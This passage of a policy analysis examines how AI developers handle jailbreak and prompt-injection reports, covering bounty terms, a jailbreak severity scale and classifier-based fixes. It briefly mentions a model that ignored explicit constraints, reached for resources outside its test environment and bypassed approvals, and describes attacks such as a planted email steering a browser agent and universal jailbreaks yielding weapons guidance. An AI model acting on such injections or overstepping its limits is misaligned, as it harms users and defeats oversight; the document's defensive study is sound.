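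This conclusion applies only partly to a jailbreak of a chatbot. Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly discussing research that people could misuse, and they discussed unsafe defects in the technology only in an appendix. By their criteria, a served model has one clear advantage over a lock, since the developer can change it centrally, as it would a website. Other criteria count against disclosure, because the weakness may lie deep in how the model works and copying a published prompt can take very little skill. They argue that publication most helps people who can use a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it, and for an easy jailbreak that could be a large group.

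Supporters of disclosure accept much of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an embargo because, they say, a powerful jailbreak isn't safe to post openly before the developer has patched it. But we can't predict how fast a developer will respond from how dangerous a jailbreak is to publish, and a dangerous one might well get the fastest fix. A report of biased performance doesn't help attackers, so publishing it could do good by warning users even if the developer ignored it.

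### Who bears the harm

Publicity about a vulnerability costs a software vendor money largely because the flaw harms its customers, who can switch to another vendor. Publicity about prompt injection costs an AI developer money in the same way, since these attacks usually harm the developer's own users.

A jailbreak instead harms third parties, such as the owner of a computer that the user then attacks. These people may not be the developer's customers or know that a model was involved. Customers may even dislike the fix. Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which inconvenienced honest programmers for protection that mostly benefits others.

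One way to put this into the cost model is to split the losses:

cost to the developer = cost of the fix + λᵤ × users' losses + λₜ × third parties' losses

For most jailbreaks, users' losses are close to zero, so the developer's incentive to fix the flaw quickly depends almost entirely on λₜ, the share of third parties' losses that it bears. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the losses are as large as before but all fall on third parties, and that the developer bears 1% of them where the software vendor bore 10%. The date that minimizes the developer's costs is then about day 190 if the flaw stays secret and day 95 if it is public from the start. Publicity still halves the wait, but the developer takes three months to fix a public flaw that the software vendor would have patched in one.

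Google's rewards depend on the same distinction between users and third parties. The company pays up to $20,000 for reporting an attack that alters a victim's account or data in one of its main products, and nothing for reporting a jailbreak in the user's own session. This fits the cost model, although Google gives a different reason for the policy.

The press can raise λₜ by damaging a developer's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, so a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing. But a developer can limit the damage by playing down the severity, which it usually grades itself, or by keeping the finding confidential. Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without its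 consent. OpenAI's equivalent puts all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. These terms keep dangerous details away from attackers, but they also prevent anyone who signs from threatening to publish.

Courts could make a developer pay third parties directly, and Temizkan and colleagues found that software vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. But liability can also discourage a response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's own records of a risk might later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives the developer a reason to leave private reports unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. An understaffed safety team would explain the silence as well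 as fear of liability would. Publication should weaken the legal incentive to stay silent, because plaintiffs have access to a public report whether or not the developer answers it.

The most serious documented consequence for a developer came from a regulator. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government put export controls on it and its sister model, Mythos 5, after learning of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the one exploit in the report. If so, the consequences for Anthropic were far out of proportion to the harm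 from the jailbreak.

Besides introducing the new classifier, Anthropic opened a channel through which anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 without a non-disclosure agreement and publish the finding once both sides agree on timing. Its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks stayed closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the weapons risks are no less severe. Anthropic may also have judged that weapons-related findings are more dangerous to publish. Either way, the government acted because it learned of Amazon's report, so a researcher who can reach a regulator may be able to pressure a developer without publishing anything.

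## Whether developers accept a report as a flaw to be fixed

Software vendors seldom dispute that a buffer overflow is a bug, but an AI developer that receives a report about its model may answer that the model behaved as expected, or that the report should go through a feedback form. The developer then has no fix planned, and publicity can't speed one up unless it also changes the developer's mind about what counts as a flaw.

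### What companies say they accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined which reports AI companies say they will accept. (An earlier version was called *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.) They drew their sample from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. Merging duplicates left 264 companies, from OpenAI and DeepSeek to makers of data science tools. For each one, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the company's website, and security.txt files, which websites use to list where to report security problems.

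Piao and colleagues found a way to report vulnerabilities at 168 of the 264 companies and found none at the other 96 (36%). About 40% of the companies paid for reports, and 16% had a formal policy but no payment. Most of the others with a reporting channel offered only an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI-specific problems. The researchers split the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 units of one idea each and labelled them by theme. To check the labelling, two of them independently labelled the same 100 units, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

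They then counted how many companies explicitly accepted or refused each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accept | Refuse | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other customers' data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by collecting enough of its answers. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. (In places the paper gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but its own counts come to 45% and 14%.)

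These shares come from very few policies. Of 264 companies, three said they accepted reports of jailbreaks, eight said they didn't, and 253 took no explicit position. Still, the order of the rows suggests that companies readily accepted reports of harm to their customers' data or their own intellectual property, but were much less willing to accept reports about what a model wrote. The cost model predicts a similar pattern, since a developer bears less of the harm when it falls on third parties. But a data leak is also easier to verify than a harmful answer, which could produce the same order.

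How a researcher describes a flaw may therefore affect whether a company accepts it. A prompt injection that exposes a customer's files is also unauthorised access to data, and no company in the study refused reports of that. Piao and colleagues argue that a company should pay to fix such a leak whether the attacker used a prompt or a database command.

### Why companies refuse reports

Eight companies excluded AI reports that showed no measurable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five objected that researchers couldn't reproduce the results reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Google said it rejected jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities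 that can be fixed directly".

Google's second reason has some mathematical support. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST has proved that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. This is a good reason not to promise a model free of jailbreaks, but a weaker reason to refuse a report of a particular jailbreak, which the developer may well be able to block. Software vendors don't expect to remove every vulnerability from a large program either, but they still patch the ones they hear about.

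The claim that a model is behaving normally is harder to answer. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spellchecker to refuse to correct the spelling in an abusive letter. On this view, people expect AI companies to prevent more kinds of harm, but the technology hasn't created a new kind of vulnerability. The comparison works better for hallucinations, which developers list among their models' known limitations, than for jailbreaks. When a developer trains a model to refuse weapons questions and advertises the refusals, a jailbreak makes the model do something the developer has said it shouldn't.

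Developers also have to decide where their responsibility ends and the user's begins. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. In the bounty rules it published in May 2026, Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible for this and doesn't count it as a vulnerability. Under the same rules, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation, so a researcher can get a response and a payment even though the product's behavior doesn't change.

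### Three postures

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups by their posture towards AI reports.

- Proactive (46 companies). Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists. Eight, including OpenAI, kept AI problems out of the main programme but offered an unpaid side channel.
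- Silent (115 companies). These had a way to report vulnerabilities but had not updated their policies for AI. For 49 of them, the bounty platform that hosted the policy had added its own categories for AI flaws, so a researcher could file a report without knowing whether the company would take it.
- Restrictive (103 companies). Seven of these refused AI reports outright. The other 96 had no reporting channel of any kind.

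A company's group doesn't reliably predict what it will fix. Google is among the nine most supportive companies but excludes jailbreaks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, even though it is in the silent group. Most of the "restrictive" companies may never have considered the matter, since many are probably young firms without a formal security process.

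Policies have also been changing quickly. Piao and colleagues used archived web pages to trace 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The first was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Of all the changes, 38% defined what a company would accept, while 19% defined what it wouldn't. Thirteen companies added AI flaws to their accepted scope in 2024. OpenAI has since opened its safety bounty, which covers some prompt injection, so the 2025 figures probably understate what companies accept now.

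However, few companies accept reports of the flaws that get the most press. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 incidents at the sampled companies, taken from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it overstates how common these failures are, but that bias is useful here because it means the incidents were public. Most companies evidently still don't treat such failures as reportable flaws after years of publicity, although they may work on them through their own testing and training.

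### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

The general policies contain little information about the few companies whose models matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the options at five developers in August 2026. The table combines their account with Anthropic's own policies.

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak report | Terms or reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, for accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
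| Anthropic | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No non-disclosure agreement and no payment; publication once both sides agree on timing |
| Anthropic | Email address for other jailbreaks | No payment mentioned |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No acknowledgement from the button; no guarantee of action from the form |
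| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | None described |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | Automated reply in the one case described |

A researcher whom neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts into its bounty program has no formal way to report, under agreed terms, a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to contact staff personally to get attention, which most outsiders can't do.

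Anthropic makes the clearest promise to reply. It says it will acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days and do its best to keep the researcher informed. But the promise is in a policy that covers infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, so it may not apply to a jailbreak emailed to the separate address. The policy also asks researchers to tell nobody about a vulnerability in Anthropic's systems until they have written confirmation from the company. Unlike CERT/CC's 45-day rule, it sets no date after which they may publish anyway, so although Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, it has no deadline to meet.

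Researchers can tell other developers about the same flaw more easily under some of these terms than under others. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to every AI company a vulnerability affects, and promises never to restrict such reports. Participants in the Fable 5 programme have the same freedom. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether participants in the two weapons bounties may warn a second developer.

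In each case the developer itself judges the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participants in the weapons bounties can't see the grading criteria, and that a finding one company puts in its top class might barely interest another. A developer and a reporter can also disagree about whether there was a jailbreak at all. When a hacker published what they called a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't show one. Enough outside pressure can apparently lead a developer to fix a flaw it doesn't consider serious. Anthropic trained its new classifier while the US export controls were in force, although it regarded the behaviour in Amazon's report as a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

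A developer can also invite reports before it deploys a safeguard. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards for universal jailbreaks of classifiers the company had not yet deployed. A jailbreak found at that stage is easy to accept, since no customer depends on the classifier and nobody outside the programme has to know that it failed.

### The case for secrecy about weapons

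Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a weapons-related jailbreak should stay confidential until the developer has blocked it, and they cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Even after the jailbreak is blocked, some of the evidence that it worked may be unsafe to publish, because it may include weapons instructions the model gave.

This justifies withholding the prompts and answers, perhaps permanently, but it doesn't obviously justify forbidding a researcher to say, a year after the fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and that the developer took four months to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but allow a general account once the developer has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. They would also let participants inform governments and other affected developers. They think the current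 agreements do more for developers' reputations than for public safety.

Strict terms may also reduce the number of reports. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some users of the forum Hacker News objected to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 on similar grounds, and complained that a participant whose submission OpenAI rejects has no recourse. These comments come from people who chose to speak up, so they don't show how many capable researchers stay away. But Anthropic itself has written that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on a black market.

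### Does fear of liability keep developers silent?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers leave reports unanswered for fear of legal liability. Legal scholars have warned that a record of a known risk can help a plaintiff prove negligence, and a reply to the researcher could serve as such a record.

They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI, as evidence that liability worries developers. OpenAI retreated after a public backlash, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. The episode suggests that OpenAI wanted less liability, but it doesn't show whether this affects how its staff answer emailed reports of flaws.

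Fear of liability may discourage developers from investigating a report thoroughly, but nobody has shown that it explains why they don't respond. Ignoring a report doesn't remove the evidence that the developer was warned, because the researcher still has a copy and even an automated reply shows that it arrived. A court might also judge a developer that ignored a warning more harshly than one that investigated it. The legal scholars' concern applies less well to reports from outsiders, because it was originally about developers documenting the risks of their own models, where the company controls whether a record exists. Anthropic also faces the risk of lawsuits, yet it promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three days.

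Researchers also have legal worries, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the rest. Anthropic's safe harbour covers research that follows its vulnerability policy, but that policy excludes jailbreaks. It is therefore unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak is protected, and a cautious researcher may decide not to report it.

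### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Arora and colleagues found that software vendors patched severe vulnerabilities sooner than mild ones, so the severity a developer assigns to a jailbreak may affect how soon it responds. AI developers had no common way to rate severity. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic drafted a severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published the details in July 2026. In late November, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft.

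The table shows what earns a low or a high score on each of the four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The model gives expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
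| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output dangerous enough to require a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a jailbreak that is worse when combined with others that are still unfixed.

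This rule partly addresses the worry that developers will understate severity, because a company can't calculate a high score and then lower it. But a company that also assigns the four scores can still rate the jailbreak low at the start. For instance, a zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it when no other tool could, the capability gain would be very large. Breadth would score zero if the jailbreak found only this vulnerability, ease of weaponisation would score high if it worked on the first try, and discoverability would score zero if the researcher told only the developer.

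If the researcher now posted the technique online, its discoverability score would go from zero to the maximum. The other three scores would stay the same, but the total might rise enough to reach a higher level. The assessor could also raise the level without publication, because the listed grounds for doing so include a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, even if the prompt were on every hacking forum, because any scanner can detect Log4Shell. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's other examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain rates CJS-0.

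It makes sense to give public jailbreaks a higher rating, because more people can use them. But this means that a researcher who keeps a jailbreak confidential gets a lower rating for it than one who posts it, and might wait longer for a fix. How much longer depends on what each level requires of the developer, which is mostly unsettled. Anthropic has said that it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It also said it was setting up a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock. It has announced no response times for the lower levels.

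The nearest equivalent for software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Most people use its base score, which describes the vulnerability itself and doesn't rise when the vulnerability is made public. Resilient Cyber criticises CVSS for ignoring whether attackers are using a vulnerability and whether the affected system is exposed to them. The US government has since replaced CVSS scores with a decision procedure called SSVC for setting federal agencies' patching deadlines. Anthropic's draft avoids part of this problem by considering how easily a flaw can be discovered. But it gives no separate score for what the model is connected to, even though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

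Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale that AI developers maintain for their own models, and would prefer one from an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The newsletter's author helped found OWASP's own scoring project, AIVSS, and so has a stake in the choice. Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity, so developers can't use it to judge the urgency of a report about a biological weapons jailbreak or a biased hiring model. AIVSS, which was at version 0.8 in July 2026, covers a wider range of problems, including data poisoning and agents that act against their users' aims.

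## What fixing a model costs and how long it takes

Publicity can speed up a fix only if one is possible and the developer can finish it sooner by working harder. AI developers have several remedies, which take from a few hours to many months. The table lists them roughly from quickest to slowest, except that withdrawal comes last because it costs the most.

| Remedy | What the developer changes | What it has to retest | Main cost |
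|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Instructions that precede every conversation | Answers on unrelated subjects | Side effects on other answers |
| Block accounts or inputs | Access rights and text filters | Whether the block catches honest users | Honest users locked out |
| Update a safety classifier | A small model that screens traffic | The new attack, old attacks and harmless requests | Harmless requests refused |
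| Roll back | Which version it serves | Very little, since it has served that version before | Whatever else the newer version improved |
| Train the model further | Some or all of the weights | Everything the model does | Computing, staff time and possibly lost ability |
| Train a new model | The whole model | Everything the model does | Months of work, mostly for other purposes |
| Withdraw the model | Public access | The safeguards it will return with | All use of the model |

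### Prompts, filters and accounts

A developer can edit a system prompt in minutes, but the prompt applies to every conversation, so a sentence aimed at one jailbreak may also change answers on other subjects. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar remedy, in which a language model wrote text to neutralise known jailbreaks and the system added it to the end of each user's message. This worked better than retraining a classifier when the language model had only the original jailbreaks to work from. With more examples, it barely improved, and the retrained classifier did better.

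*What Victims Take Away* (2026), a study of players who attacked each other's defences against prompt injection, gives some idea of how fast a simple defence can change. When players changed their defences after a breach, the median delay was 2.9 hours, and attacks of the same type then succeeded less often. Where players changed nothing, such attacks still succeeded 55% of the time. Quick repairs were not typical, however, since the player returned within a week after only 27% of breaches.

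Developers can also filter inputs. Peng and colleagues tried a filter that checked for telltale patterns of text. Given one example of each jailbreak technique, it cut the rate of successful attacks more than fifteenfold, but it did much worse against slightly altered attacks.

Account bans work against people who have to experiment. In the summer of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI switched off its bans so that the testers could continue. By the end, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), developing such a jailbreak set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account. Bans protect much less once a working jailbreak is public, because someone who copies it doesn't need to experiment. Banned attackers can also open new accounts.

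Some flaws in AI products need only ordinary software repairs, which can be quick. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a hijack of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed it within one business day. On 4 August 2025 the security company Aurascape reported a flaw involving the temporary virtual machines that a ChatGPT feature used, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks. These cases don't show how quickly a developer can change a model's behaviour.

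### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

In 2024 Peng and colleagues argued that developers should learn to block new jailbreaks quickly, since nobody had built a safeguard that withstood every one. They tested this approach in a simulation.

1. They took six published jailbreak techniques and collected successful examples of each.
2. They showed a defence a few of these examples, and in the hardest test only one per technique.
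3. A language model wrote about 1,000 variants of each technique, aimed at different harmful requests.
4. They used the variants, along with harmless queries, to adapt the defence. They compared five defences, including the added text, the pattern filter and a retrained input classifier.
5. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that still get past the safeguards, on new attempts with the same techniques and on altered versions that the defence had never seen.

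The retrained classifier did best. Given one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on those techniques and more than 15 on the altered versions. These figures are averages over GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

Much of the benefit came from the machine-written variants. Attacks of both kinds together succeeded about 12% of the time when the classifier was trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it was trained with all the variants. A developer with one good report can therefore produce most of the training data itself.

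The classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. But the researchers took the harmless training queries and the test queries from the same collection, WildChat, and they acknowledged that this probably made the result look better.

Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer would notice successful jailbreaks, and they didn't measure how many days a response would take. They set the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the new classifier for weaknesses. They warned that a quick response is inadequate if a single harmful answer can do great damage.

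A Chinese security company, Sangfor, has since tried much the same approach on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the company's safety classifier, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples in about five hours. Checking the samples and selecting those the current classifier gets wrong, plus some it gets right, takes another three hours. Training takes about six hours on eight H100 chips.

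The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the new classifier needs a corrective round of training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same job. The main training run uses 48 chip-hours, which would cost about $150 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A large AI developer could easily afford that, though a classifier for a frontier model may be bigger and need more testing.

Before release, the classifier has to score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. The score, called F1, falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. Retesting is necessary because a fix for one threat can weaken the classifier elsewhere. One update lowered its score on a public test of ordinary screening from about 78 to 74, although later updates recovered most of the loss. Sangfor trains each version afresh from the same base model, so it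 can return to the previous version if an update is bad.

Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a less common language, because the models that wrote the training data were weak in that language, and staff took over.

These results support Peng and colleagues' main claim, but Sangfor starts from 30 examples rather than one. Its system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks that build up over a long conversation. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, which sells the product.

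The 16 hours begin only when someone has found the problem, which can take far longer. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposed a classifier that updates itself when it detects unusual prompts. Ming and colleagues found that it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation, because the requests looked ordinary. Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that it hadn't noticed for eleven months, according to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An outside report, public or private, could have shortened that delay.

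### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Some jailbreaks require a change to the classifier's design as well as new training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from written rules, so that it could rewrite the rules and retrain when a new threat appeared. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this first system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

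Testers later found two types of attack in which the request and the answer each looked innocent but were harmful in combination. More training examples would probably have been of limited help, because the classifier for answers did not check them against the requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single one that checks the answer, as the model writes it, together with the request. Testers then found serious jailbreaks about half as often per attempt, but computing costs rose by 50%.

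The screening was split into two stages to reduce its cost. A cheap check covers all traffic, and only the conversations it flags go to the more expensive classifier. Because the cheap check doesn't refuse anything itself, it can flag many harmless conversations without annoying users.

In the final version, the low-compute check is a linear probe. While a model writes, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for how harmful the text looks. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

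If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, the classifier reads the conversation too. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. But a probe reads the activations of a particular model, so the developer presumably has to retrain the probe whenever the model's weights change.

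The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here means one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
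| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing costs is large and clear. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. The security gains are less certain, because the last three designs had so few serious jailbreaks that the differences between them could be due to chance. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in the third design, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final design during about 1,700 hours of testing.

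Anthropic says that its new system cut refusals by 87%, from 0.38% of requests to 0.05%, or about one in 2,000. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the drop to about 0.05% was closer to a third. The researchers don't explain the difference, but they may have set the older design's thresholds differently or measured it on different traffic.

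### Changing or replacing the model

If a recent update caused the flaw, the developer can return to the previous version. OpenAI did this within days in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. A rollback needs no new training, but it doesn't stop the many jailbreaks that also work on the older version.

Further training changes the model's weights. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the company's browser agent. OpenAI trained a second model to write prompt injections, try them on a simulated copy of the agent, and revise them based on how the agent reacted. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the injections that work. In December 2025,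 it reported that it had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users after finding a new class of attacks.

OpenAI gave no figures for the time or computing this took, so we can't tell from this case whether further training is quick. But the company presents further training as a routine remedy that it repeats as new attacks turn up. It also expects prompt injection will probably never be completely solved.

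Developers fix some problems only in the next model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than Mythos 5 to ignore explicit constraints in pursuit of a user's goal, or to try to reach resources outside its test environment when its task is impossible. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 a few months after Mythos 5, and first had to test the whole model again, including whether it would help with weapons or cyberattacks and how well it resisted prompt injection. Mythos 5.1 can still sometimes bypass approvals.

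Counting the full cost of a new model as the cost of a fix would be misleading, because Anthropic would have trained one anyway. But if a flaw can only be fixed in the next model, the fix depends on that model's schedule, and one embarrassing article is unlikely to bring the schedule forward by much. This is the biggest difference between AI developers and the software vendors that Arora and colleagues studied.

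Withdrawing a model works immediately against any flaw, but few developers would choose to do it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for almost three weeks after a government order. Developers lose less if they withdraw a model from only one subject. Anthropic did this for biology from the start, sending almost all biology questions to a less capable model.

### Long-term work or a few examples?

Some flaws take long-term work to fix, as Google says jailbreaks do, but a few examples can be enough to fix others, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave replied.

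A few examples are most likely to be enough when a jailbreak has a recognisable form and the request is clearly forbidden, because the classifier only has to learn to recognise something it already blocks in a new form. Sangfor's results on three such techniques suggest that this can take a day. The updated classifier also did well on versions of the attacks that other researchers had published.

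A fix takes longer if the classifier lacks information it needs, as in Anthropic's first system. Anthropic published its two designs a year apart, although the engineering may have taken much less time. The institute's tests of OpenAI's safeguards produced a dozen or more reports. Some required changes to the product, others required changes to how OpenAI enforced its policies, and only some required classifier training.

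Google's claim is strongest for flaws with no clear boundary between good and bad answers. A classifier can block instructions for a weapon, but it can't easily detect that a chatbot has been slightly too flattering, or that a hiring model marks down one group by a few points on average, because each answer may look fine on its own. Blocking suspicious answers wouldn't help much, since users would still need an unbiased answer. The developer usually has to train the model differently and check its behaviour across many cases. Prompt injection falls in between, because filters stop some attacks but OpenAI also retrains the agent.

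Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, allows for this difference in its disclosure deadlines. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a fix can be a filter, a stronger system prompt or another change that doesn't alter the model's weights. If only retraining would solve the underlying problem, Mindgard will consider that when the developer asks for more time, provided the developer installs interim protection such as a filter. Extensions are generally up to 30 days, and Mindgard may renew them if the developer keeps making progress. It may also decline to treat a flaw as fixed if simple rewording gets past the filter.

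This seems a sensible compromise, because the deadline applies to the remedy that extra effort can speed up, and the slower work gets more time. Unfortunately, the policy is unclear about how long the deadline is. One passage sets a limit of 90 days, and another says Mindgard will publish 30 days after its first report.

### What a fix costs in usefulness

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its classifier couldn't yet tell dangerous research from ordinary biology with enough confidence. In an unsigned test on seconds0.pages.dev, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. The test was small and the source is weak, but the result fits Anthropic's account. Blocked users got an answer from another model instead.

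Anthropic then spent several weeks on the update that loosened this classifier. It rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and checked that the classifier still blocked dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced blocked biology questions by about 85%. The classifier still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons.

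If a small classifier takes hours to train, most of those weeks must have been spent deciding what to allow and testing the result. The average refusal rates in the table above are low, but a system that refuses one request in 2,000 overall may still refuse much of what a toxicologist asks.

Similar trade-offs came up in cybersecurity. The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's report interrupted routine programming more often. With Fable 5.1, the company cut interruptions by about 60% per session, partly by letting the model look for software vulnerabilities. Looking for vulnerabilities was most of what the jailbreak in Amazon's report had made Fable 5 do, although Fable 5.1 still doesn't write exploits. Anthropic evidently decided that some of the behaviour it had blocked in June was worth allowing.

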